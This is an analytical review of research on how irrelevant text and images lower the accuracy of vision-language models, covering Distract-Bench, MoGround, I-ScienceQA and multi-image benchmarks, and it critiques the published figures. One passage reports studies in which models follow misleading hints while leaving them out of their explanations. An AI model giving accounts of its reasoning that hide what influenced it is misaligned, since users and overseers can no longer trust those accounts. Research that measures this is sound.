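On matched questions, agreement is only 2.2 points lower under distraction than under corruption. The contrast with 91.1% looks large mostly because the questions are different. However, distraction hurts the reasoning models more than the base models, while corruption hurts both about equally.

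The published figures also allow an estimate of how many answers each problem broke. Let *d* be the share of questions on which the two models' outcomes differ, and *J* the overlap, meaning the errors both models make divided by the errors that at least one makes. If *e*<sub>b</sub> and *e*<sub>r</sub> are the shares of right answers that the base and reasoning models lose, then

$$e_b + e_r = d\,\frac{1+J}{1-J}$$

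and the gap between them, *e*<sub>r</sub> − *e*<sub>b</sub>, is the extra loss reported for each pair. For Qwen3-VL under distraction, *d* is 9.9% and *J* is 0.204, so the two losses add up to 15.0%. The gap is 3.3 points, which makes them 5.8% for Instruct and 9.1% for Thinking. The other pairs work the same way:

| Reasoning model | Corruption: base / reasoning | Distraction: base / reasoning |
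|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 17% / 21% | 12% / 26% |
| MM-Eureka | 18% / 16% | 14% / 16% |
| MMR1 | 18% / 21% | 14% / 17% |
| Vision-R1 | 18% / 15% | 13% / 20% |
| OpenVLThinker | 18% / 16% | 13% / 18% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14% / 13% | 6% / 9% |

These flip rates cover only questions that both models in a pair answer correctly on clean images. The first five rows share a base model, and its estimated losses barely vary across those rows, which suggests the calculation is reliable.

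Both base models lost more answers to corruption than to distraction. Among the reasoning models, Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision lost clearly more to distraction, MMR1 and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking lost more to corruption, and MM-Eureka lost about the same to each. On the six general benchmarks in the larger pool, corruption lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 12.3 points and that of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct by 11.0, far more than distractors lowered either model's accuracy on Distract-Bench.

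This evidence doesn't show whether distraction or poor image quality is the bigger problem, because the size of each loss depends on how the testers choose to alter the image. For example, one of the 20 "corruptions" replaces the picture with a blank, which leaves the model no chart to read.

### How solid is the gap between base and reasoning models?

Distractors lowered the Qwen3-VL Instruct model's score by 6 questions out of 506 and the Thinking model's by 20, a gap of only 14 questions. They changed more of the Instruct model's answers than its drop of 6 shows, although Sun and colleagues describe it as nearly unaffected. On clean images, both models answered about 394 of the same questions correctly. With distractors, Instruct got roughly 23 of these wrong and Thinking roughly 36, including 10 that both missed. For Instruct's score to fall by only 6, distractors must also have corrected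 at least 17 of its wrong answers.

Under distraction, the Instruct model alone lost 13 questions and the Thinking model alone lost 26. If both models were equally easy to distract, a split at least that uneven would occur roughly one time in twenty, so the result only suggests that the Thinking model is easier to distract. The Thinking model also lost more right answers than the Instruct model under corruption in the larger pool. The gap there was 2.7 points, close to the 3.3-point gap under distraction.

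The case is stronger for Qwen2.5-VL, mainly because of three of its variants. The share of right answers lost was 14.2 points higher for R1-OneVision than for the base model, 7.1 points higher for Vision-R1 and 4.8 points higher for OpenVLThinker. For MM-Eureka and MMR1, the gap was about a dozen questions at most, which could easily be luck. The five comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same base model on the same questions. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B happened to do well on the distracted images, all five gaps would look too large.

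### Does the distractor show up in the reasoning?

Sun and colleagues also counted how often each model mentioned the distractor in its output. GPT-5 did so in 53.4% of its wrong answers and 9.1% of its right ones. The other nine models showed the same pattern, in most cases with a narrower gap. The rates were 67.7% and 32.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and 33.8% and 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Sun and colleagues infer that models bring distractors into their reasoning, treat them as evidence and reach wrong conclusions as a result.

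This surely happens in some cases. One item asks how many complete sleep cycles a chart of sleep stages contains, and the distractor marks five periods of REM sleep. Several models reasoned that each REM period belongs to one cycle and answered five, but the benchmark's answer is four.

But the percentages don't show how often mentioning the distractor caused an error. A model that can't solve a hard question may discuss everything in the picture, including the red note, and would have failed without the note too. GPT-5 gave about 57 wrong answers that mentioned the distractor, but its score fell by only 18 questions, and it had already got about 93 wrong on clean images. Unless distractors also corrected many of its answers, it would have failed many of those 57 questions anyway.

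Models that mention distractors more often don't consistently lose more accuracy, either. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct mentioned them in 37.5% of its outputs, more than any other model except its Thinking counterpart, yet had the smallest drop in accuracy. Vision-R1 and its base model both mentioned them in 19.0% of outputs, but Vision-R1 lost nearly twice as many points.

On the wave question, whether a model mentioned the note about frequency didn't show whether the note misled it. R1-OneVision mentioned the note and correctly dismissed it in favor of wave height, but still chose the wrong answer, C. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking also mentioned the note, dismissed it for the same reason, and wasn't misled. The published excerpt from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer doesn't mention the note, but that model also chose C. The note may have influenced the model anyway, or the model may have misread the waves.

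Hints that recommend a wrong answer can also influence a model without appearing in its explanation, and this effect is well documented. Such hints aren't distractors in the strict sense, because they conflict with the evidence, but they show how much a model's explanation can differ from what influenced its answer. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that VLMs, even those trained to reason, rarely mention subtle biases in images.

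Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 questions about the colours of polygons, all of which it answered correctly without hints. When marks on the image indicated a wrong answer, the model chose that answer 44 times, and in 40 of those cases it didn't mention the marks. Adding a written hint for the same wrong answer raised the errors to 49, but the model mentioned a hint in all but 6 of those cases.

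In small tests of recent closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna followed misleading hints on 19 of 22 questions about art style and visual similarity and never mentioned the hints. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned them every time. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used different procedures for different models, so these counts can't be used to rank them.

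A better test of cause would use only questions the model gets right on clean input, and compare how often its answers mention the distractor when they become wrong and when they stay right. An even better test would delete the sentence about the distractor from the reasoning trace, let the model continue from there, and check whether the right answer returns. The doubt is only about whether the errors arise through the written reasoning. It is much clearer that the edited images cause errors, since each model answered the same questions with and without the edits.

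### What the added distractors are like

Even then, the edit changes more than the distractor, because GPT-Image2 redraws the whole picture, and small changes elsewhere could cause errors of their own. People checked the images, but Sun and colleagues report no control in which the image model redrew a picture without adding anything. A second control, with an unrelated red label of the same size, would have helped separate the effect of the distractor's meaning from the effect of adding a conspicuous mark.

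The distractors are also more conspicuous and more deliberately misleading than ordinary clutter. The prompt given to GPT-5.5 calls for bright red annotations in bold type with thick strokes, placed near a related part of the figure, along with the wrong answer that each annotation should produce. In one seed example, a picture puzzle, the solver must find the option that matches a description of five kittens. A red oval labeled "Five Cats" surrounds a wrong option. The label is true but covers only part of the description. Distract-Bench therefore measures how models handle prominent, misleading annotations. Its accuracy drops are probably larger than a single everyday distractor would cause, although everyday images tend to contain many more distractors.

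At least one of the published items seems to have a wrong answer key. It shows a horizontal line, f(x) = c, and asks whether the function is even, meaning symmetrical about the vertical axis. Without the edit, the answer is yes. The added note restricts the function to x ≥ 0, which rules out that symmetry. Seven of the eight open models used the note and answered no, which is correct for the edited picture. Only Qwen2.5-VL-7B ignored it and answered yes. If the benchmark still counts yes as correct, that base model is marked right for overlooking relevant information, and all five of its reasoning variants are marked wrong. The REM item is debatable for a similar reason, since the number of REM periods has some bearing on the number of sleep cycles. A handful of such items would matter little for R1-OneVision but could account for much of the gap in the closer pairs.

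OpenVLThinker's results are the strongest reason to test the two problems separately. It kept slightly more of its right answers than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both in the large corruption test and on the 506 matched questions. But distractors reduced its accuracy twice as much as they reduced the base model's. Testing both models only with noise, blur and fog would have given a developer no reason to expect this.

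## Which does more harm, irrelevant text or irrelevant images?

Irrelevant text can hurt the same VLM more than irrelevant images on one set of questions and less on another. Liu and colleagues added text to questions about images and images to questions about text, and concluded that text generally hurts performance more. Later measurements don't support this as a general rule, and much of the text in the early tests was false as well as irrelevant.

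### Four ways to clutter a science question

The benchmark behind that conclusion, I-ScienceQA, has 8,100 altered items from ScienceQA, a collection of multiple-choice school science questions. Some of the original questions come with a picture and some with a written hint. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of multimodal language model towards distractions*, an earlier version of the study, describe four conditions, each with its own random sample of 2,000 questions:

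- Added image: a question without a picture gets one from an image generator, such as a landscape or a piece of abstract art.
- Inserted image: a question with a picture gets a stock photograph beside it. In another 100 items, an image editor painted objects such as pets into blank areas of the original picture.
- Added hint: a question without a hint gets a short text by GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model.
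- Inserted hint: GPT-3.5-turbo works distracting material into an existing hint.

The table gives the accuracy drop in percentage points for the 15 models with both clean and distracted scores. A minus sign marks a gain.

| Model | Added image | Inserted image | Added hint | Inserted hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 5.90 | 4.63 | 7.25 | 3.05 |
| InternVL2-2B | 4.60 | 3.27 | 9.05 | 2.15 |
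| InternVL2-8B | 1.00 | 2.67 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
| InternVL2-26B | 1.95 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-7B | 3.25 | 2.39 | 5.90 | 1.25 |
| LLaVA-13B | 0.90 | 2.50 | 4.70 | 1.30 |
| LLaVA-34B | 0.55 | 2.04 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| CogVLM2-19B | 1.60 | 1.88 | 8.10 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 6.35 | 8.25 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 7.65 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.30 | −6.60 | 6.95 | 3.05 |
| VL-Rethinker | −0.30 | −6.15 | 5.75 | 1.25 |
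| MM-Eureka | 1.05 | −6.62 | 6.65 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 2.14 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
| o4-mini | −0.60 | −1.04 | 0.40 | 1.90 |

Added hints lowered scores by 5.1 points on average and added pictures by 1.5, and every model lost more from the hint. The results were much less one-sided when the hint or picture was inserted. The inserted picture lowered scores more than the inserted hint for seven of the 15 models, including GPT-4o and all four InternVL2 models.

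Larger models mostly lost fewer points. In the LLaVA family, added hints lowered scores by 5.90 points at 7 billion parameters and by 2.00 at 34 billion. InternVL2-26B, however, lost twice as much as the 8B version. LLaVA's training data, like InternVL2's, included ScienceQA, which may account for some of this resilience.

Several of these numbers look wrong. Three models, all either Qwen2.5-VL-7B or reasoning models built on it, scored more than six points higher with an irrelevant stock photograph inserted. They scored 85% to 89% with the photograph and 78% to 83% without it, but their clean scores in the other three conditions were 85% to 90%. Something probably lowered the clean scores in the photograph condition, perhaps the way the testers presented the original pictures.

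The zeros for Qwen2-VL are suspicious too. Both versions got exactly the same score with and without the added picture, on 2,000 questions. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues added a picture to questions that already had a distracting hint, and both versions again scored exactly the same in both hint conditions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models essentially ignored the picture. The ties are also what one would see if the picture never reached the models. (A smaller slip is that the results table labels o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, as GPT-4o mini.)

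### When the added text is false

The larger problem is what the hints contained. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote some of them to be irrelevant, but others to be contradictory or misleading. For VL-Rethinker, Liu and colleagues break the loss from added hints down by type:

| Type of hint | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Contradictory | 3.0 |
| Misleading | 2.9 |
| Ambiguous | 1.4 |
| Irrelevant | 1.3 |
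| Non sequitur | 0.0 |

The exact sizes of the drops are doubtful, because the overall drop can't be 5.75 points if the largest drop for any type is 3.0. The same analysis also includes an impossible figure for VL-Rethinker, 89.67% of answers right both times. But the order is plausible, and it matters for the comparison because hints can contain false claims about a science question, unlike generated landscapes. Liu and colleagues were therefore partly comparing false text with irrelevant pictures.

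Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Modality Interference in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that text placed before a question about a photograph lowers accuracy much more when it conflicts with the picture than when it is only irrelevant. On Caltech-101, a standard set of object photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B classified 97.0% correctly with no added text, 92.8% with stray text from scanned forms, and 57.4% with a description that falsely linked a wrong option to the picture. InstructBLIP-7B, an older open model, fell from 90.3% to 83.6% with the stray text and to 17.5% with the false description.

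The ranking also reversed on Liu and colleagues' second benchmark, which adds distractors to RealWorldQA. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with added text and to 57.0% with an added picture. LLaVA's fell from 56.5% to 54.4% with text and to 47.8% with a picture. GPT-4o lost about three points either way. RealWorldQA questions are about pictures, so an added picture competes with the one needed to answer the question. The I-ScienceQA questions used to test added images had no picture to begin with.

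### Questions that only one source can answer

A fairer comparison needs irrelevant material that doesn't conflict with the evidence. Zhou and colleagues built their dataset, MoGround, for this purpose. In its main set, each answer is in either the picture or the caption, never both. To enforce this, they filtered the questions by having a commercial model try each one with the picture alone, the caption alone, and both together.

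Of 14,373 candidate questions, 3,671 passed. Questions about charts failed most often, at 85.9%, and those about radiology images least often, at 46.9%. Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 3,418 items. Two of the researchers checked 250 items by hand, and each found that the one-source rule held for about 97%. The seven open models in the study also did no better than chance on the picture questions when given only the captions.

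The next table shows how often adding the true but irrelevant caption turned a right answer about the picture into a wrong one. Grounding strength is accuracy from the picture alone. All values are percentages.

| Model | Grounding strength | Flip rate, all | Photos | Charts | Paintings | Radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 88 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 12.7 |
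| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 82 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 78 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 68 | 10.8 | 6.7 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 8.9 | 10.6 |

Average flip rates were highest for charts (11.3%) and radiology images (10.5%), compared with 6.8% for photographs and 6.2% for paintings. Paintings had a slightly lower rate than photographs, although Zhou and colleagues group paintings with charts and radiology images as "non-natural" images that make models more distractible.

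The wording of the caption matters as well as its length. On average, true captions flipped 7.8% of right answers and meaningless filler flipped 3.6%, so close to half of the flips might have happened with almost any added text. Same-length captions from other pictures in the same domain flipped 5.8%, and the true captions' words in random order flipped 5.6%.

Adding an irrelevant picture to the caption questions made at most 0.5% of right answers wrong. This doesn't establish that irrelevant text does more harm than irrelevant images, because the caption questions were too easy for a fair comparison. Every model answered at least 99% of them correctly from the caption alone, usually with so much confidence that a picture had little chance of changing the answer.

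Zhou and colleagues therefore assembled a harder set from two existing benchmarks. It has 2,261 questions about photographs, each with an irrelevant caption, and 2,496 exam-style reading questions, each with an irrelevant picture. All values are percentages.

| Model | Grounding strength, pictures | Grounding strength, text | Flip rate from added text | Flip rate from added picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
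| InternVL3-8B | 96 | 96 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 99 | 85 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 | 91 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90 | 90 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 96 | 82 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 86 | 74 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85 | 66 | 5.3 | 8.8 |

For five of the seven models, pictures now did more harm than text, although InternVL3-8B's difference is small enough to be chance.

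Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that whether text or images distract a model more depends on the questions as well as the model, though they call it a property of the individual model. In the main set, LLaVA-1.5-7B flipped on 13.6% of picture questions and 0.5% of caption questions. In the harder set, the same model flipped more often on the reading questions. In a third set of 125 items, with captions that a person wrote to tempt models towards wrong options, text distracted all seven models more than images did.

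### Does weak evidence explain the difference?

Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that a model is most easily distracted when it is least able to use the relevant evidence. If it reads passages less reliably than pictures, irrelevant pictures will change its answers about passages more often than irrelevant passages change its answers about pictures.

They tested this on the harder set by comparing two differences for each model. One is grounding strength on text minus grounding strength on pictures. The other is the flip rate from added text minus the flip rate from added pictures. Across models, the two differences have a correlation of +0.86, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line.

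Seven models is a small sample for this claim. Even if the models were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98, and they aren't independent, since five of them contain a Qwen language model. The correlation stays above 0.79 when any one model is dropped, so no single model produces it.

A larger analysis treats each combination of model, domain and source of the answer as one data point. Across 70 such points, the correlation between grounding strength and flip rate is −0.90, and the fitted line, in percentages, is

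$$\text{flip rate} \approx 27 - 0.26 \times \text{grounding strength}$$

A model that answers 90% of questions correctly from the relevant source alone should then switch to a wrong answer on about 3.6% of those questions when irrelevant content is added. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the figure should be about 11.4%.

Models differ in more than grounding strength, so Zhou and colleagues also lowered each model's grounding strength by shrinking the pictures in steps, and measured the flip rate each time. Across these 84 points, the correlation between grounding strength and flip rate was −0.91, which largely rules out differences in training data or design as the explanation. The number of parameters hardly correlated with the flip rate, at least between 2 and 8 billion.

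It is harder to rule out lucky guesses, which raise a weak model's flip rate. Shrinking the pictures also leads to more guessing, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The line also fits poorly for the captions that a person wrote to mislead. The open models' average grounding strength on those picture questions was 75%, for which the line gives a flip rate of 7.5%, but the actual average was 27.4%. Zhou and colleagues tested two newer commercial models on the same questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which had grounding strengths of 87% and 95%. The line gives flip rates of 4.4% and 2.3%, but the models flipped on 9.1% and 11.7% of their right answers. There were only 63 questions, so these rates represent about 5 flips out of 55 right answers and 7 out of 60. Both models flipped less often than the open models' average, but grounding strength alone predicted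 their flip rates poorly.

Cai and colleagues tested stray text and unrelated pictures on the same models, so their results provide an outside check. The first three columns show accuracy drops on picture classification with stray text from scanned forms added, and the last three show drops on written questions with an unrelated phone app screenshot added.

| Model | Mini-ImageNet | Caltech-101 | Food-101 | OpenBookQA | MMLU | ARC |
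|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.4 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 10.6 | 6.7 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 0.4 | −2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 16.6 | 12.3 | 6.0 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B fits the explanation well. It classified 97% to 99% of the pictures correctly but answered only 69% to 86% of the written questions correctly, and it lost almost no accuracy when stray text was added but a great deal when screenshots were. InstructBLIP-7B doesn't fit, because it was much weaker on written questions than on pictures yet lost more accuracy on pictures. This may be because it scored only about 35% on MMLU and ARC without distractors, which is so close to guessing that its score had little room to fall even if many of its answers changed.

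Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results also point in opposite directions in the two studies. In Zhou and colleagues' harder set, added pictures changed only 0.7% of its right answers to wrong ones. Those reading questions came with a passage that contained the answer, whereas OpenBookQA and MMLU mostly test what a model remembers, without a passage to consult. The pictures differ as well. A screenshot is an image file, but much of its content is text, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category of distractor.

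### How an irrelevant sentence shifts an answer

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, looked at what happens to a model's preference between two answers. They took yes/no questions about pictures and added a random Wikipedia sentence of about 21 words after each question, discarding sentences that seemed related to the picture. For each question they computed the margin, which measures how strongly the model favours "Yes":

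$$m = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A positive margin means that the model answers yes. If *m*₀ is the margin without the sentence and *m*<sub>c</sub> the margin with it, then

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

This is an affine relation, meaning a scaling followed by a constant shift. The slope *a* is the share of the original preference that remains, and *b* is the shift towards one answer regardless of the picture.

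On POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether objects are present, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an *a* of 0.55 and a *b* of −1.05 when a phrase introduced the sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image". The table applies these values to three invented questions, with yes and no as the only possible answers.

| Margin without text | Probability of yes | Margin with text | Probability of yes | Result |
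|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.60 | 65% | Stays yes |
| 1.5 | 82% | −0.23 | 44% | Flips to no |
| −1.0 | 27% | −1.60 | 17% | Stays no |

A "Yes" answer changes to "No" unless its original margin is above 1.05/0.55, or about 1.9 (a probability of 87%). Answers above that threshold stay "Yes" but become less confident.

Several results support this account. The formula explained 92% of the variation in margins on POPE questions that Wang and colleagues did not use to fit it, with more neutral wording. A constant shift alone explained 76%, and scaling alone 64%. Two new random assignments of sentences gave almost identical values of *a* and *b*. With the "possibly related" wording, LLaVA changed 42.2% of its answers on the questions with the smallest original margins and 0.1% on those with the largest.

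Wang and colleagues also estimated *a* and *b* on some of the questions and used them to undo the shift on the rest. Accuracy on POPE had fallen from 86.1% to 78.0%, and the correction brought it back to 84.6%, which would not have happened if the disturbance were purely random.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar dependence on confidence in multiple-choice questions. Before adding the caption, they measured the gap between a model's scores for the right option and the highest-scoring wrong option. In a pair of answers where only one later flipped, the flipped answer had the smaller gap 87% of the time in the main set and 92% in the harder set. They also estimated the model's preference among the four options at each layer. The options stayed nearly level until somewhere between 45% and 89% of the way through the layers, where distracted models abruptly settled on a wrong one.

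### Limits of the formula

Wang and colleagues propose that the shrinkage comes from attention. Attention weights sum to one, so the new tokens take some weight away from the picture and the question. If the original tokens keep a share λ of the weight, and *m*<sub>C</sub> is the margin that the added text would produce by itself, then roughly

$$m_c \approx \lambda m_0 + (1-\lambda)\,m_C$$

which has the same form as the fitted line. They present this as a motivation for the formula and not as a full causal explanation.

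One of their own experiments counts against the simplest version of the idea. Longer text should take more weight and reduce the slope, but when the sentence came before the question, the slope rose slightly, from 0.70 for short sentences to 0.74 for long ones. If the number of tokens determined the harm, a picture with a thousand tokens would also be a far worse distractor than a short sentence, but Zhou and colleagues did not observe this.

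The introductory phrase may matter more than the irrelevant sentence. On POPE, the "possibly related" phrase with nothing after it changed 13.5% of LLaVA's answers, compared with 16.5% when a Wikipedia sentence followed. Position matters too, because placing the phrase and the sentence before the question changed only 3.7%. (These figures count changes in either direction, so they aren't flip rates in the sense used for MoGround.)

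The push towards "No" depends on the answer words. When Wang and colleagues asked for "True" or "False" instead, the "possibly related" text raised LLaVA's share of positive answers from 44.1% to 86.6%. The slope was still well below one, at 0.51, so the loss of confidence is more general than the push towards "No".

The formula fits least well where irrelevant text does the most harm. On MME, a benchmark with a broader mix of yes/no questions, text with the "possibly related" phrase lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy from 87.6% to 60.1%, and the line explained only 42% of the variation in the model's margins. The same kind of text without the phrase did not lower its accuracy.

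The size of LLaVA's drop in accuracy is also uncertain. In the main results, which use the answers the model wrote, "possibly related" text lowers its accuracy on POPE by 0.3 points. In the correction experiment, which uses answers inferred from the margins, the same kind of text lowers it by about 8 points. Wang and colleagues report that the two methods agree on more than 90% of answers, but they don't reconcile these results.

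Losses were smaller in more ordinary settings. Irrelevant retrieved passages lowered the four models' scores by 0.1 to 1.9 points on questions about photographs, and a conversation history that didn't match the picture lowered them by 1.4 to 4.7 points. Wang and colleagues didn't test irrelevant pictures, so the formula explains how text can change an answer but doesn't show whether text distracts models more than images do.

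### Separating irrelevant from false

Another dataset, IR-VQA (Yang, Jiang and Zhao, 2026), adds plausible but irrelevant text and images. Zhou and colleagues object that it doesn't guarantee that only one source in each item contains the answer, so distraction may not be the only reason accuracy drops.

*Words or Vision* (Deng and colleagues, 2025) pairs pictures with matching, irrelevant or corrupted text. Wang and colleagues cite it as evidence that VLMs rely too much on added text, and fitted their formula to some of its questions. The formula explained 58% to 92% of the variation with irrelevant text, but only 36% to 57% with corrupted text. One plausible reason is that the false information in corrupted text pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer on each question, so its effect varies between questions.

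*ENTRAP-VL* (Goyal, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds such distinctions into its design. It studies contextual entrainment, an effect documented in *Llama See, Llama Do*, in which words in the input become more likely to appear in the output, whether or not they are relevant. Of its 1,500 handmade items, 800 add text to a question about a picture, under eight conditions, and 700 add a picture to a written question, under three conditions.

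The conditions differ in whether the added material is related to the item and whether it is true. For a picture of a doormat that reads "welcome", Goyal and colleagues call a statement contradictory if it is false of this mat but could be true of another, such as that the mat reads "departure". They call a statement counterfactual if it is false of every mat, such as that the mat makes people lose weight when they step on it.

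Whether a distractor counts as related depends on the scene, not its general category. One item shows the Taj Mahal and asks about the creatures flying above it, which are birds. Kites and drones count as related distractors because they fly, while cats and fish count as unrelated even though they are animals. Testers could use these labels to measure how much harm irrelevant text does once they exclude false statements, which they can't learn from the I-ScienceQA averages.

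Goyal and colleagues deliberately report no model results, so ENTRAP-VL doesn't yet show whether irrelevant text or irrelevant images do more harm. Anyone who uses it to compare the two will have to check that the text and image questions are equally hard without distractors. In MoGround, making the text questions harder was enough to reverse the result for most models.

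## Why do extra images hurt when the model knows which one matters?

The comparisons so far added one picture or one passage to a question. People often send a VLM several pictures at once, such as holiday photographs or all the scans in a patient's file, when only one of them matters. The model then has to find the relevant picture and answer from it. The extra pictures can cause errors even when the model is good at finding the relevant one. When asked, Qwen2.5-VL-7B picks the right picture out of six about nine times in ten, but the other five still lower its accuracy.

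### The first many-image tests

Two benchmarks from 2024 showed that extra images lower accuracy. In *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks*, Sharma, Saxon and Wang (2024) built LoCoVQA, a program that takes a question about one image and mixes that image with up to 35 others. They tested nine models, all now outdated. On open-ended questions about photographs, every model's score fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling lowered a model's score by about the same number of points. The pattern was the same whether the images came one after another or as tiles in a single large picture.

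Given only a photograph of a person on a horse and the question "What activity is this?", Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "horseback riding". With three more photographs in the sequence it answered "tennis", with eight more "bowling", with 15 "surfing" and with 24 "frisbee".

These replies look sensible, since the question doesn't make clear which photograph "this" refers to. Sharma and colleagues tried to prevent this ambiguity by having GPT-4 list up to five things visible in each image and rejecting sets in which the lists overlapped, but a horse and a tennis racket pass that check. A photograph of a tennis match gives this question a second legitimate answer, so it isn't strictly a distractor, and some unknown part of the decline comes from ambiguity. Another part comes from missing answers, as OpenAI's GPT-4V returned nothing for 425 of 5,072 questions when given 36 images in sequence.

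*Visual Haystacks* (Wu, Biamby and colleagues, 2024) avoided the ambiguity by identifying the relevant image through something it contains. A typical question is whether there is a dog in the image with a truck. Only one image has a truck, though some of the others have dogs. With only the relevant image, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.4% and GPT-4o 82.5%. With 99 other images added, they scored 57.4% and 55.3%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The task was still feasible with 100 images, since a simple pipeline that used an object detector to look first for the truck and then for the dog fell only from 90.2% to 77.5%.

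An unfavourable position for the relevant image in the sequence also lowered performance by up to 25%. Gemini did best when the relevant image came early, and GPT-4o did worst when it came in the middle. Several open models, when given five images or fewer, did best when it came last, right before the question.

Wu and colleagues concluded that the models' main weakness is retrieval, or finding the relevant image among the others. Their results fit that explanation, but a model could also give a wrong "yes" because it found the right photograph and misjudged it.

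### Can the models find the right image?

Huynh and colleagues set out to distinguish these two errors. In a selection failure, the model errs because it picks the wrong image as the relevant one. In-context corruption is an error that distractors cause even though the model or the prompt has correctly identified the relevant image.

They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, each answerable from one image, and added one, two, three or five distractors:

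- CLEVR (3,554 questions) asks about the sizes of computer-drawn shapes.
- CV-Bench (2,560) asks about counts, positions, depth and distance.
- MIMIC (1,500) asks how many objects of some kind there are.
- What'sUp (820) asks where one object is in relation to another.
- BLINK (618) tests low-level perception, such as which of two points is closer.

The distractors resemble the relevant image in style, so a model can't use style to tell which image is relevant. In 1,619 of the CV-Bench questions, the object being asked about has a coloured box around it, so Huynh and colleagues drew boxes of the same colours on the distractors. They also reworded questions that referred to "the image" and used the new wording with the clean input as well.

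The three models were Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Averaged over models, benchmarks and the order of the answer options, accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one distractor and 13.3 points with five. With five distractors, accuracy fell most on What'sUp, by 23 to 32 points, compared with 6 to 8 points on BLINK.

Huynh and colleagues measured selection by asking each model which image it needed to answer the question. The table shows how often each model chose correctly from six images, where guessing would give 16.7%.

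| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 99.4% | 84.1% | 29.8% |
| MIMIC | 99.1% | 80.5% | 34.3% |
| CV-Bench | 88.0% | 61.6% | 25.9% |
| What'sUp | 85.4% | 57.7% | 34.3% |
| BLINK | 81.7% | 51.9% | 26.5% |
| Average | 90.7% | 67.2% | 30.2% |

With five distractors, the three models lost almost the same amount of accuracy: 13.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 13.6 for InternVL3 and 13.3 for LLaVA-OneVision. This suggests that choosing the wrong image wasn't the main cause of the losses. If it were, LLaVA-OneVision should have lost far more than Qwen2.5-VL.

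LLaVA-OneVision's poor selection scores may partly be an artefact of how it was asked to select an image. With three distractors, it chose the second image in 35% to 60% of cases, although the relevant image was second only about a quarter of the time. It also seems to use the right image more often than it can name it. On What'sUp with five distractors, it named the right image 34.3% of the time. If it had answered from the right image only in those cases and otherwise guessed among the four options, it would have scored about 48%, but it scored 61.8%. Huynh and colleagues call selection this model's dominant failure, but the test cannot establish that.

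### Naming the right image, or deleting the others

Researchers compared several ways of helping Qwen2.5-VL, which is good at selecting the relevant image. In one, the prompt says which image is relevant and tells the model to ignore the rest. In another, the model first chooses an image, then answers with all six still present. In a third, the model chooses an image, and the researchers delete the other five before asking the question again.

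| What the model receives (Qwen2.5-VL) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The relevant image alone | 80.5% |
| Six images, no guidance | 67.4% |
| Six images, after the model chooses one | 68.8% |
| Six images, with the relevant one named | 69.7% |
| Only the image the model chose | 76.7% |

Adding extra images lowered the model's score by 13.1 points. Telling the model which image was relevant recovered 2.3 of those points. Having it pick the relevant image before answering recovered 1.4 points overall, and about a quarter of the loss on questions where it picked correctly. Deleting the images it didn't pick recovered 9.3 points overall, and all of the loss on questions where it picked correctly.

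Telling the model to ignore five images helps far less than removing them. Full recovery was guaranteed when the right image was chosen and the others were removed, because the input was then identical to the clean input.

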